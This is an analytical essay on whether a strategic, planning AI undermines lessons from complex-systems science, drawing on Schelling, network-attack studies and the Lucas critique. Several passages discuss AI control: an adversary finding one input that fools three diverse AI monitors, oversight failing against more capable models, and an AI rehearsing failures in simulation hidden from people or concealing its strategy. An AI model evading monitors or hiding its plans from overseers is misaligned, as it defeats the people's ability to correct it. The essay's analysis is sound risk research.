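# Strategic agents versus rule-following components: whether a planning AI breaks complex-systems models

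## What complex-systems models assume, and the argument from planning

Complex-systems science studies collections of many interacting parts, such as ant colonies, cities, power grids and financial markets, whose joint behaviour is hard to work out from the parts taken singly. In recent years several researchers have applied its lessons to artificial intelligence and drawn conclusions about how AI could do harm and why people might struggle to govern it. Sceptics reply that the models behind those lessons mostly describe parts that react to whatever is next to them, while an advanced AI might form a picture of the whole system, predict how everyone else in it will respond, and choose its acts for their effect on the whole. On this view, complex-systems science is of little use for understanding such an AI. Whether the sceptics are right depends partly on what the models assume and partly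 on what happens in real systems when one of the parts begins to plan.

### Schelling's segregation model

The economist Thomas Schelling published the standard example in 1971. In it, two groups of agents are scattered over a square grid, with some squares left empty. Each agent looks at the eight squares around its own. If n of those squares are occupied, s of them by the agent's own group, the agent stays if s/n is at least a threshold B and otherwise moves to an empty square. This is the agent's only rule. With B at one third, an agent is content to live among neighbours who outnumber its own group two to one. A full chequerboard of alternating groups would satisfy every agent, including those in the corners.

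When agents are scattered at random and all eight neighbouring squares are full, about one agent in seven starts with too few of its own kind nearby. Those agents move, and each move changes the count for others. Suppose an agent has eight neighbours, three of them its own kind, which is enough. If one of the three leaves, the agent has two out of seven, about 29 per cent, and wants to move too. The leaver can also unsettle agents of the other group where it arrives. One with two of its own kind among six neighbours was content, but the newcomer makes it two among seven. Each move can prompt others, until the agents sit in solid blocks rather than anything like a chequerboard. In a common computer version of the model, agents who want at least 30 per cent of their neighbours to be their own kind end up with around 70 per cent on average.

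Schelling's agents are rule-followers, meaning that they respond to local signals by a fixed or slowly learned rule and do not represent the whole system. Each agent sees only eight squares and has no concept of a city. The segregated city is an emergent outcome, a collective result that arises from interaction and that no participant chose. It results from feedback, which Dan Hendrycks describes in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025) as a circular process in which a system and its environment affect one another. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when one departure prompts the next, while negative feedback damps it, as in Hendrycks's example of a beehive. A forager carrying water has to find another bee to take the load. When too much water comes in, the search takes longer, so the forager is less likely to advertise the source and fewer bees fly out for more.

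Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, use Herbert Simon's 1962 definition of a complex system as a large number of parts that interact in a non-simple way, so that someone who knew every part, and every rule by which one part affects another, would still find it "not a trivial matter" to work out how the whole behaves. Hendrycks gives a similar working definition but concedes that complexity can be a feature of our understanding and not of the system. Physicists needed decades to show that the pressure and temperature of a gas follow from averages over its molecules. Superconductivity looked irreducibly collective until they found that they could treat pairs of electrons, instead of single ones, as the basic units. If complexity is partly a measure of what the analyst does not know, then a much better analyst might face less of it.

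A planner is an agent that models the whole system, including its own effect on it, and chooses actions by their predicted effect on the whole. Schelling's model has no planners, but mid-twentieth-century American housing markets had people who came close. In a practice called blockbusting, real-estate speculators frightened white owners into selling cheaply with talk of Black families moving in, then resold the houses to Black buyers at a markup. The speculators understood the tipping process and profited from it, while the owners still reacted much as Schelling's agents do.

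### How researchers reason from emergence to AI risk

Emergence-based reasoning about AI means inferring risks from general features of complex systems, such as feedback, cascades and resistance to control. In a short version of the argument from 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, described deep neural networks as complex adaptive systems themselves and argued that the traditional engineering virtues of reliability, modularity and redundancy would not be enough to control them. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was once a doctoral student in Steinhardt's lab, develops the idea in a long chapter and extends it to the companies that build AI and the societies that use it. Kolt and colleagues, two legal scholars and a mathematician, ask what follows for regulators.

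All of them use "emergence" sometimes for new abilities that appear inside a network as it grows, and sometimes for what happens among many agents, human or artificial. The sceptical reply is mainly about the second sense. Between them, these writers draw four conclusions: harm can arise without intent, nobody can predict the whole from the parts, the system is hard to control, and diversity among systems helps contain failure.

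Schelling's result that harm can arise without intent also applies to newer systems. Kolt and colleagues point to algorithms that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers act on the predictions, real prices shift, and the shifted prices enter the next round of predictions. The errors of one AI model can likewise enter the training data of its successors and compound. They also describe coupled networks, in which a power cut takes down internet service, which then causes further power cuts. Such harm doesn't have to start with a defective AI, since commercial incentives may lead firms to put systems into high-stakes uses without enough safeguards. Steinhardt went further and described emergent goals. He observed that, for parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, society behaved as if it aimed to hold the reproduction number (the number of infections each case causes) close to one, because people grew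 less careful as cases fell and more careful as they rose. Many policies were surprisingly ineffective as a result.

The claim that nobody can predict the whole from the parts has two supports, which are easy to run together. One is ignorance of how the parts will combine. A hundred army ants on bare ground walk in circles until they die, while tens of thousands behave as a colony, and a close study of one ant would not reveal this. Hendrycks compares drug development, where researchers need clinical trials because they cannot think through every interaction in the body, and he concludes that making AI safe will take experiment and some trial and error. The other support is chaos in the mathematical sense, which remains even when the forecaster knows the rule completely. Hendrycks illustrates it with the logistic map, a toy equation for a population that breeds and then runs short of food:

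xₙ₊₁ = r · xₙ · (1 − xₙ)

Here xₙ is the population as a fraction of the largest that the environment can support, and r is its rate of growth when resources are plentiful. At r = 3.2 the population settles into alternating between two sizes. Above roughly 3.57 the model enters its chaotic regime, and two starting populations that differ very slightly soon follow unrelated paths. Even with exactly the right equation, long-run forecasts fail because no measurement of the starting value is exact. Kolt and colleagues draw a legal conclusion from unpredictability in general. The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk by effects that are actual or "reasonably foreseeable", and in their view this definition largely ignores the way risks cascade through connected systems.

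Steinhardt's main theme was that complex systems resist control, which he illustrated with everyday examples. A city builds highways to relieve congestion, but the new roads attract more drivers and traffic gets worse. A park brings in a predator to reduce an invasive species, and the predator eats the native animals too. A central bank lowers interest rates to help growth, and investors take risks that end in a bubble. Kolt and colleagues infer that regulators should act early, on incomplete information. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which does the most good before anyone can be sure it is needed. The harm from delay often multiplies as a failure spreads, while the burden of early precautions, such as extra guardrails after a worrying interim test, tends only to add up. Hendrycks's chapter concludes that AI safety is a "wicked problem", which calls for continuing effort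 and has no final solution.

Developers adapt a few large foundation models to many uses, so one flaw can appear in all of those uses at once, and Kolt and colleagues stress that the resulting failures may be correlated. Steinhardt suggested that a diverse population of AI systems may be safer, because if one acquires an unwanted goal, others that do not share it may act to stop that system. But he added that differences in goals among individual systems might, under economic and selective pressure, lead to worse goals for the population as a whole.

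### The argument and its two conclusions

The sceptical reply is easier to assess once its steps are explicit. A fair reconstruction runs as follows.

1. Complex-systems models explain collective behaviour by parts that are rule-followers.
2. The regularities in those models hold because the parts keep to their rules.
3. An advanced AI would be a planner.
4. A planner departs from a rule whenever departing serves its ends, and it can exploit the rules that others keep.
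5. Once a capable planner is present, its aims and abilities settle the outcome, and feedback, cascades and the adaptation of others do little to shape it.

The first four premises support only the weak version of the argument, which is that a planner changes the regularities, so anyone who relies on models built on rule-followers must derive those models again. The new models may still contain feedback, cascades and results that nobody chose. The strong version, that a planner makes emergence-based reasoning about AI risk worthless, also requires premise 5, which is a much larger claim. Premise 5 looks most plausible if a single system takes over, and least plausible if many systems together gradually displace human control.

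Even the weak version does not necessarily hold. The blockbusting speculator's profit depended on neighbourhoods continuing to tip as before. A planner can exploit a regularity without breaking it, and then the old model needs an extra input and perhaps little else. Premise 2 may also be too strong, because a pattern can be robust enough to appear under many different rules, including some fairly clever ones, and so not depend on the parts following one particular rule.

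The four inferences also depend on rule-following components to very different degrees, so some could fail while others hold. The inference that diversity helps contain failure depends on them most. Suppose three different AI monitors each miss one attack in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss the same attack one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). This multiplication is valid for accidents, but not for an adversary who searches for one input that deceives all three monitors. The joint failure rate is then the chance that such an input exists and that the adversary finds it, which might be close to one. Kolt and colleagues themselves note that vulnerability to an adversarial attack can carry over between models built on similar architecture. Diversity still helps, because systems that differ more should share fewer weaknesses, but the one-in-a-thousand estimate depends on components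 that do not plan.

The claim that complex systems resist control depends only partly on the assumption that their components don't plan. When people try to control an AI that plans, the claim gets stronger, because the AI would resist on purpose as well as adapt. The claim is less certain when the AI does the controlling. Expecting the world to be as unmanageable for an AI as it has been for central banks and park wardens assumes that the AI could not model the responses that surprised the wardens. A reader of Steinhardt's essay also objected, with some justice, that most of his examples are single attempts, whereas a controller who tries repeatedly can learn from each failure. An AI with a good simulator might go through many of its failures in simulation, where people wouldn't see them.

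A complex system remains mostly unpredictable when some of its parts can plan. Chaos limits a planner's forecasts as it does anyone else's, though a better forecaster can see somewhat further ahead before the errors grow too large. Working out how the parts combine becomes harder, if anything, because a planner changes its behaviour as the situation changes, which makes past data a poorer guide. The exception is that knowing a capable planner's goal may let an observer predict where the system will end up, even when nobody could have worked it out from the behaviour of the parts. Similarly, an amateur playing a chess champion can predict the result without being able to predict the champion's moves.

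The inference that harm can arise without intent hardly depends on the components being rule-followers. It claims only that such harm is possible, so an AI that intends harm adds a second possible cause of disaster without removing the first. Unintended harm can also arise when every agent is intelligent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium leaves both players worse off than if both had cooperated, even though each reasoned correctly and neither wanted that result.

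The argument from planning has no canonical text. The oldest similar idea is a remark that David Krakauer, a complexity researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, credits to the physicists Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann: "Imagine how hard physics would be if particles could think." The closest formal argument is Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of the models economists used to advise on policy, which was not about AI. As an objection to emergence-based reasoning about AI, the argument appears in fragments, mostly in readers' comments. One reader of an earlier online essay by Hendrycks asked why a theory of systems built by and for humans, whose intelligence is limited, should apply to an intelligence above the human level. The same reader worried that systems theory developed around dangerous machines whose builders could learn from accidents, whereas a misaligned AI might leave nobody to learn.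 After Steinhardt recommended high-quality oversight from the start of training, a reader replied that real oversight is impossible once the model is far more capable than its overseers. Another reader objected that deliberate killing has taken far more lives than accidents have, and that uncontrolled complexity is therefore the lesser danger. These comments contain most of the argument's parts, but none explains why planning in particular, rather than intelligence or bad intent, should invalidate the lessons drawn from complex systems.

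### Whether the field leaves planning out

One objection to premise 1 is that it misdescribes the field. John Holland, the computer scientist who developed genetic algorithms, listed "internal models" among the basic mechanisms of complex adaptive systems in his book *Hidden Order* (1995). Some internal models are tacit. A bacterium that swims up a glucose gradient in effect predicts food in that direction, though it represents nothing explicitly. Others are overt, as when a chess player considers several lines of play before moving. The theory therefore included agents that anticipate at least 25 years before anyone applied it to language models.

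Krakauer builds the same point into the definition of the subject. In *The Complex World*, he contrasts closed, reversible and predictable domains with open, self-organizing and adaptive ones. In a podcast interview, he said more bluntly that complex systems all "internally encode the world in which they live". A microbe's genome, a brain and a computer all do this. A hurricane does not, so Krakauer would not count it as a complex system, however turbulent and hard to forecast it may be. He said that researchers in the field have to "theorize about theorizers". If he is right, the field exists to study parts that model their surroundings, and Schelling's agents, which have only a threshold, are rather poor examples of them.

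Work that applies complex-systems theory to AI also covers people who scheme. A review question in *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, part of the website for Hendrycks's textbook, describes a tax on bachelors in Argentina around 1900. The state waived the tax for any man who could prove that a woman had refused him, so bachelors paid women to say they had. The answer provided treats this as an emergent social phenomenon, self-organizing and adaptive, although everyone involved knew what they were doing. Steinhardt expected an objection based on the opposite of premise 1, that neural networks might fit the theory badly because their components are not adaptive agents, unlike the people, animals and firms in the standard examples. He answered that something like agency may form at levels between the single neuron and the whole network, and that the network in any case interacts with users and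 companies, who are already agents.

This raises another difficulty for the strong version. If an AI learns to plan, it does so because training has organized a vast number of simple components that do not plan. Steinhardt worried about this process, in which a network learns to optimize and picks up goals that nobody specified. This kind of reasoning is about how a planner gets its goals, so it keeps some value whatever the planner does afterwards.

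Complexity economists have also made their agents cleverer, though not omniscient. In *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, a written dialogue on the LessWrong forum between habryka and Nora_Ammann, Nora_Ammann described how these economists replace the perfectly rational, identical actors of older theory with agents who have limited rationality, memory and different ways of learning, in markets that need not be in equilibrium. These agents are still some way from being planners, but they are more sophisticated than modelled ants because they learn from one another.

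A commenter in the same LessWrong discussion disputed Krakauer's definition, objecting that self-reference is not the core idea of the field. He described complex-systems science as the physicist's way of thinking, extended from the very small and the very large to things with many interacting pieces. In his view, its most useful tools are the mathematics of networks, statistical mechanics, information theory and phase transitions. None of these tools requires parts that think. Part of his evidence was that many of the field's best-known figures trained as physicists. Some policy writing also supports his view. New America's *Complexity and Global AI Governance* describes complex systems as collections of individual agents that "interact locally" and therefore evolve in surprising ways, which is roughly premise 1.

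The complaint against premise 1 therefore succeeds only in part, because the premise is false of complexity science as a whole but true of many of its best-known models. An internal model of one's surroundings is much less than a model of the whole system with oneself in it. Holland's bacterium anticipates food but takes no account of how its feeding will change the supply for other bacteria. The Argentine bachelors understood the tax well enough to cheat it without a theory of the marriage market. Unlike them, a planner has a grasp of own impact, the effect of an agent's action on the aggregate it is trying to predict, which economists call market impact when they study markets. Complexity science has room for agents of this kind, but there are none in the models of ant trails, sandpiles and collapsing power grids from which writers on AI take their most striking lessons.

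habryka and Nora_Ammann disagreed about how much the difference matters. Economic forecasts affect the economy. When the World Bank issues a prediction about a country, for example, investors respond to it. habryka agreed that this happens but doubted that the effect is large enough to justify the added complexity in most models. He argued that supply will equal demand whether or not anyone has heard of supply and demand. He allowed some exceptions, such as Moore's law, which may have held for so long partly because semiconductor firms set their internal targets by it. Nora_Ammann thought the effect matters a great deal, though more over decades than from year to year, and she pointed out that supply does not always equal demand, as in financial crises. She also admitted that evidence is hard to get, since nobody can observe the economies that would have developed under other theories.

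### Three questions for every case

Definitions will not settle that disagreement, but we can look at what happened to the old regularities in systems where some of the parts have begun to plan. Such systems exist in markets, games, computer networks and populations of AI agents, and the same three questions apply to each.

If the old regularity survives unchanged when a part plans, even the weak version of the argument is wrong about that case. If the regularity fails, a pattern that vanishes does more damage to emergence-based reasoning than one that returns in altered form once someone rederives the model. Blockbusting suggests another possibility, that the regularity persists and the planner exploits it.

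The planner's advantage may not last once other agents adapt to it. In co-adaptation, agents change their behaviour in response to one another, so each one's environment keeps changing. A trader who discovers an underpriced share pushes up its price by buying it, and rivals who notice the pattern will push it up sooner next time. Premise 5 requires the advantage to last, or at least to last long enough for the planner to do something irreversible with it. If the others catch up quickly, the planner becomes one more adapting part, and models of such parts apply to it again.

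A lone planner among rule-followers may well get the result it wants. When every agent plans, each one's forecast has to include the others' forecasts, as it does for people deciding whether to go to a bar they will enjoy only if most of the others stay at home. The strong version of the argument from planning requires that some planner still chooses the outcome. If none does, the outcome is fully emergent, even though every agent that produced it was thinking about the whole system.

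## Networks under random failure and under deliberate attack

Network science offers perhaps the clearest case for the argument from planning, because one well-known model behaves in opposite ways depending on whether its parts fail at random or are attacked deliberately. Large networks often keep working when their components break. Internet routers fail all the time, for example, yet global outages are rare. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) traced this tolerance to the wiring of certain networks, and found that the same wiring makes them vulnerable to anyone who chooses which parts to remove.

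The two model networks each have 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, so a node has four links on average. In the homogeneous network, every pair of nodes has the same chance of being linked, and most nodes end up with close to the average number of links. The scale-free network grows one node at a time, and each new node is more likely to attach to nodes that already have many links. As nodes follow this rule, a few hubs with a great many links emerge, while most nodes have only a few.

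The physicists then deleted nodes, either at random or starting with the most connected. When they deleted 5 per cent of the scale-free network at random, the average shortest path between the remaining nodes did not change. When they deleted the best-connected 5 per cent instead, the average doubled, and the network broke into small fragments once about 18 per cent were gone. Under random deletion, single nodes dropped off and the main cluster slowly shrank, with only a faint sign of a break near 75 per cent. Albert and colleagues repeated the test on maps of two real networks. When they deleted the best-connected nodes first, a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes broke up after losing about 3 per cent of them, and a sample of 325,729 web pages broke up after losing 6.7 per cent.

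### Why random failure does so little

A toy network shows why. It has 1,000 nodes, made up of ten hubs that are all linked to each other and 99 leaves per hub, each linked only to that hub. Ten random failures miss every hub about nine times in ten, and the other 990 nodes then remain connected. An attacker who deletes the ten hubs also removes only one per cent of the nodes, but no two of the 990 leaves can then reach each other.

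Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived a general threshold for random failure, also in 2000. Imagine following a randomly chosen link to the node at its end. If the network is to hold together, that node must have, on average, at least one further link leading onward. Well-connected nodes lie at the end of more links, so the average number of links at a node reached in this way is higher than the ordinary average. It equals the mean of the squared number of links divided by the mean number of links, a ratio written κ. One of those links is the one just followed, which leaves κ − 1. If a fraction p of all nodes fails at random, each onward link still leads to a working node with probability 1 − p. The network breaks up when the expected number of working onward links falls to one, so the critical fraction p_c satisfies

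1 − p_c = 1/(κ − 1)

Squaring the number of links gives hubs much more weight. In the toy network the mean number of links is 2.07 and the mean square is 117.63, so κ is about 57 and the threshold is about 98 per cent. That figure is only a guide, because the formula assumes random wiring and the toy network's wiring is far from random. In many scale-free networks the number of nodes with k links falls off as a power of k. Cohen and colleagues put the threshold above 99 per cent for such networks with more than a million nodes and an exponent of about 2.5, then the accepted estimate for the Internet.

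Their theory also casts doubt on Albert and colleagues' finding that the homogeneous network breaks up when about 28 per cent of nodes are removed, whether at random or in order of rank. With four links per node, the formula puts the threshold for random removal at 75 per cent. If the formula is right, targeted attack breaks up homogeneous networks with fewer removals than random failure does too, and the difference between failure and attack is more general than the original paper suggested.

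A network can remain connected in this technical sense even when many surviving nodes are cut off, since the term requires only that some sizeable cluster exists. In *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, Link, LaViolette and colleagues studied finite networks in which many nodes have a single link. In one that approximated the Internet's reported distribution of links, deleting half the nodes at random left only about a quarter of the survivors in the main cluster. The toy network has the same problem, because after half its nodes fail at random, each surviving leaf has an even chance of having lost its hub. The reassuring result therefore applies more to everyday failure rates, which were about a third of one per cent for Internet routers, than to catastrophic ones.

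The same theory can describe deliberate attack if its inputs are changed. In *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, Cohen, Erez and colleagues reasoned that deleting the best-connected nodes limits how many links any remaining node can have and cuts many of the links those nodes had. With the exponent at 2.5, deleting the top 1 per cent of nodes severs about 22 per cent of the links of the rest. Cohen and colleagues could then treat the damage as random failure in a network that had lost its hubs, and apply the old threshold to it. If every node starts with at least one link, they calculated that the network breaks down when about 5.6 per cent of nodes are deleted in an attack, compared with more than 99 per cent under random failure. This fits the weak version of the argument almost exactly, because the old regularity fails badly when someone chooses which nodes fail, but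 researchers can recover a new one by deriving the model again.

The attacker in these models barely plans. It has a map of the whole network, but it deletes nodes by a fixed rule without considering how anyone might respond. A more capable attacker could presumably do more damage with the same map. On the other hand, the network in these models doesn't respond to the attack.

### The engineered Internet

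The Internet turned out to be a doubtful example. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, objected that the number of links each node has does not determine where the hubs sit in the network. They drew several small networks whose nodes had the same set of link counts. In one, the best-connected nodes formed the centre, as in the scale-free model. In another, based on Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network, they lay at the edge, and the core consisted of fast routers with few links each.

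Engineers have good reasons to build the second network. A router can handle only so much traffic, so it can serve many slow links or a few fast ones. Long cables are expensive, so operators gather traffic near the users and send it over a few fast long-distance lines. With the same limits on its routers, the engineered network carried more than 100 times as much traffic as the one with hubs at its centre. Doyle and colleagues then deleted nodes one at a time, always choosing the node whose loss would do the most damage, and let traffic find other routes. The network with central hubs was fragile, as the scale-free model predicts. The engineered network tolerated the losses well, because deleting its best-connected routers cut off only the low-bandwidth users attached to them.

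Albert and colleagues tested a map of autonomous systems, the separately run networks that together make up the Internet, whereas Doyle and colleagues studied routers. Removing a node from the first kind of map means shutting down an entire operator, not a single machine. The router study therefore doesn't refute the 3 per cent figure, but it does undermine the inference that the physical Internet has an overlooked weak point at its hubs. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* (2019) analysed three Internet maps and found that, even for autonomous systems, the distribution of links alone does not determine how well a network withstands attack.

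Networks that nobody engineered may fit the original model better. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review by Albert and Barabási, gives figures for food webs, where the nodes are species and the links connect predators with prey. The estimated threshold is around 95 per cent for random losses and around 20 per cent when the most connected species are removed first. These estimates don't account for predators switching to other prey, so they probably exaggerate the damage in both cases.

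Doyle and colleagues did not conclude that the Internet was safe from planners. Its protocols cope well when a component stops responding for any reason, because other components detect the failure and route around it. They cope much less well when a component keeps running and misuses the protocols, as in worm and denial-of-service attacks. A market manipulator does something similar by placing orders that look valid to the exchange. A planner that finds no useful hub to remove can therefore look for a mechanism to hijack. This supports the argument from planning, since a model of random breakdown would not include hijacking, but the vulnerability still comes from the system's design.

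### When the defender can respond

The static model also omits repair. Matisziw, Grubesic and Guo (2012), in *Robustness Elasticity in Complex Networks*, criticized most analyses for treating robustness as independent of the traffic between nodes, although the layout and load of real networks keep changing. Suppose the defender of the toy network joins its 990 leaves in a ring, which nearly doubles the number of links, from 1,035 to 2,025. If an attacker then deletes all ten hubs, the leaves stay connected, but a message between two of them takes almost 250 steps on average, up from at most three. The attacker can then split the ring by deleting two non-adjacent leaves.

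A defence that takes fewer resources is to move stranded leaves to the remaining hubs after each loss. This works if the attacker is slow, but each move concentrates the network further, and after nine losses the last hub holds all 990 leaves. If the attacker removes all ten hubs at once, no hub remains to take the leaves. How long the planner's advantage lasts therefore depends on the speed of repair compared with the speed of attack. An irreversible attack can succeed even against a defender who would have adapted within a day.

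### The dispute over chance and choice in risk analysis

Risk analysts have had a similar argument about human attackers. Probabilistic risk assessment, a method from engineering, arranges possible events in a branching tree, assigns a probability to each branch and calculates the expected harm. The US Department of Homeland Security used such a tree in a 2006 assessment of terrorism risk. A National Research Council committee (2008) replied that event trees alone are insufficient for such threats. It recommended methods, including game theory and exercises in which a team plays the adversary, that treat attackers as people who observe the defences and pursue their own aims.

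Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended the probabilistic approach. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, quote their central claim that all probabilities depend on the analyst's current knowledge, and that there is "no fundamental difference" in this respect between human adversaries and natural hazards. The claim has some force, because an analyst can be as uncertain about a person's decision as about next week's weather and still has to divide a budget. A game-theoretic model doesn't remove this uncertainty, because someone has to supply the adversary's aims and beliefs.

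Attackers, unlike the weather, can respond to a forecast. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who learns the ranking and always picks the middle one. The attack ranked first then has no chance of happening. Another attacker trusts the experts and picks whatever they rank first, so a random ranking would be just as accurate. The true probability of an attack depends on how the attacker uses the estimate, but the estimate doesn't account for this.

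Brown and Cox use a second example to show that secrecy solves only part of this problem. An attacker can choose option A, which both sides think would succeed with probability 0.3, or option B, with probability 0.6. A success costs the defender 100 units. The defender can reduce that loss to 10 for one option, or to 20 for both. The standard analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so it recommends defending against B alone. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and will switch to A if it wouldn't. Defending against B alone then saves 54 units on average (0.6 × 90), while covering both options saves 57.6 (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 80). If the attacker can learn very little, the standard answer is correct. Brown and Cox propose that the defender consider every set of probabilities consistent with what the attacker might know, and choose the defence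 whose worst case is least bad.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) showed in *Nature plays with dice* that a defender facing chance should concentrate money on the sites where it has most effect, while one facing a strategist should spread it to protect the most exposed sites. Suppose two sites each stand to lose 10 units, and the defender has three units of money to spend. Each unit of money reduces the loss by 1 at the first site or by 2 at the second. If chance will strike either site with equal probability, all the money should go to the second, for an expected loss of 7. A strategist would then strike the first site, where the loss is still 10. Spending two units on the first site and one on the second leaves a loss of 8 at each, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them.

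### What a planner can achieve in a given network

Both sides plan, and neither gets the result it wants. The attacker wants to inflict a loss of 10 and the defender wants no loss, but the loss is 8, which follows from the size of the budget and what a unit of money buys at each site. Both plans matter a good deal, but an observer who knew the two sides' aims and nothing about the sites could not have worked out the result.

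Ten deletions are enough to disconnect the toy network, but in a network of 1,000 nodes where every node links directly to every other, no choice of targets can disconnect the nodes that remain. The attackers may be equally intelligent and have the same goals, so this difference comes entirely from the wiring. This counts against the strong version of the argument, that a planner makes emergence-based reasoning about AI risk worthless. In the scale-free model, the wiring itself emerges as new nodes link to well-connected ones, with no plan for the network as a whole. Predicting where a planner would strike such a network, and how much it could break, still requires understanding how the hubs arose.

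## Inflation and unemployment when the public anticipates policy

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study of almost a century of British records, showing that wages tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Other economists soon restated the relationship in terms of price inflation and built this "Phillips curve" into the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. The models implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. But in the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together. The Phillips curve became the standard example of a regularity that fails because the people whose behavior produces it act on their own understanding of the system they belong to.

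In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas explained why the Phillips curve might exist. When a producer sees the price of her product rise, she can't immediately tell whether demand for it has grown, which would make it profitable to produce more, or whether all prices are rising, which would change nothing for her in real terms. She therefore treats the rise as partly real and expands production somewhat. When inflation is higher than expected, producers make this mistake together and unemployment falls. Expected inflation has no such effect.

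Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in the late 1960s that a permanent change in inflation would not change average unemployment. Economists tested this claim by simulating most of the major models, and all the results contradicted it. Lucas replied that the simulations were irrelevant because they assumed the public would keep behaving as it had under earlier policies.

### Adaptive and rational expectations

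Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, follows this rule:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years inflation has varied slightly around 2 per cent, and people expect 2 per cent. An economist plots the data and finds that unemployment equals 6 − 0.5 × inflation, which seems to imply that unemployment would be 4 per cent if inflation were 4 per cent. The government acts on this finding and raises inflation to 4 per cent.

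People with adaptive expectations forecast inflation from its past values. In the simplest case they expect last year's rate, so they still expect 2%, and unemployment falls to 4% as the economist predicted. The next year they expect 4%, and unemployment goes back to 5%. To keep unemployment at 4%, the government would have to raise inflation to 6%, then to 8%, and so on.

People with rational expectations, a concept the economist John Muth introduced in 1961, make forecasts that match the true probabilities, given what they know. They can be wrong, but no one with the same information could have predicted in which direction. If they foresee the new policy, they expect 4 per cent inflation from the start and unemployment stays at 5 per cent. If the government then delivers only 2 per cent inflation, unemployment rises to 6 per cent. The economist's old equation is now wrong, because the data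 will follow unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation. Lucas denied that this view gives people "unnatural powers of instantly divining" policy, and he expected them to adapt slowly in most cases.

The government's advantage therefore lasts until the public learns. If expected inflation closes a quarter of the gap each year, unemployment is 4 per cent in the first year, 4.25 in the second and about 4.4 in the third. A government that needs low unemployment only until the next election may be content with that.

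### Lucas's general claim and his remedy

The Phillips curve was one of three examples in Lucas's paper. He described the models of the time by an equation of the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε stands for random shocks, and θ is a set of numbers summarizing how people behave. Economists estimated θ from past data, then held it fixed while calculating the effects of a change in x. But people choose their behaviour based on the policy they expect. θ therefore depends on λ, which describes the rule that policy follows, and changing that rule changes the equation economists are using to predict the effects of the change.

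The slope of the Phillips curve can change as well as its height. In Lucas's model, producers respond to a price surprise in proportion to τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. If erratic policy then makes σ² four times as large, the fraction drops to one fifth, because producers learn that a higher price usually means inflation. A government that repeatedly uses surprise inflation to raise output therefore gets a smaller response.

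Anticipation can also strengthen a policy's effect. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax credits affect investment by assuming that firms expect each change to be permanent. But a firm that expects a credit to end next year has a reason to buy its machines now. Lucas calculated that if the credit was typically off for five years and on for one, switching it on would raise the capital firms wanted by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied.

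He proposed that economists model what people want and the constraints they face, which a change of policy leaves alone, instead of treating habits as fixed. They could then work out how people would behave under each policy rule. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes one way to do this with existing models. It adds rational expectations to versions of two models associated with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and reruns simulations of different rates of money growth. This is the kind of new derivation needed under the weak version of the argument from planning.

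Lucas restricted the remedy to policies that follow a rule the public understands. He thought that no conceivable model could forecast the consequences if a government acts without a pattern or sets out to fool people. An AI that concealed its strategy might be hard to model for the same reason. But secrecy doesn't give the government control, because its own economists can't predict how citizens will respond. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence".

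### When the government plans too

A government has reasons for its policy, and the public can try to work them out. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Herschel Grossman accepted the objection that Lucas's critique applies to his own method, and proposed modelling the policymaker's choices as well. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott had shown in 1977 that when both sides reason this way, the result can be bad for both.

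The earlier example illustrates the problem. Suppose the government would like 2 per cent inflation and 4 per cent unemployment, and tries to minimize

(unemployment − 4)² + 0.25 × (inflation − 2)²

If people expect 2 per cent inflation, the government does best by delivering 3, which brings unemployment down to 4.5. People who understand its aims will therefore not expect 2. If they expect 3, its best choice is 3.5. The government delivers what people expect only when they expect 4, and unemployment is then 5. This is a Nash equilibrium, with a loss of 2 for the government. It would lose only 1 if inflation and expectations both stayed at 2, but people wouldn't believe a promise of 2, because they know the government would be tempted to break it.

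The policymaker and the public both understand the whole economy here, yet they end up with extra inflation and no extra jobs. This outcome follows from the order of moves and the lack of a binding commitment, and neither side chose it. This result counts against the strong version of the argument.

### How much the critique matters in practice

Anticipation of policy may not have been the main reason the Phillips curve failed. Keynesian economists tested whether changes in policy had altered people's behaviour in the 1970s, and they generally looked to other causes of stagflation, such as oil prices. The logic of Lucas's critique can be right even if the effects it describes are small.

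Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, set out to measure the size of the effect. In October 1979, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve changed how it set interest rates. Estrella and Fuhrer took a backward-looking model, which predicts inflation and output from past data, and two forward-looking models of the kind Lucas recommended. They fitted all three to US data from 1966 up to the change, then compared their quarterly predictions with what happened up to 1997. For inflation, the backward-looking model's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual figures. The correlation was −0.90 for the simpler forward-looking model and 0.64 for a version in which shocks could persist.

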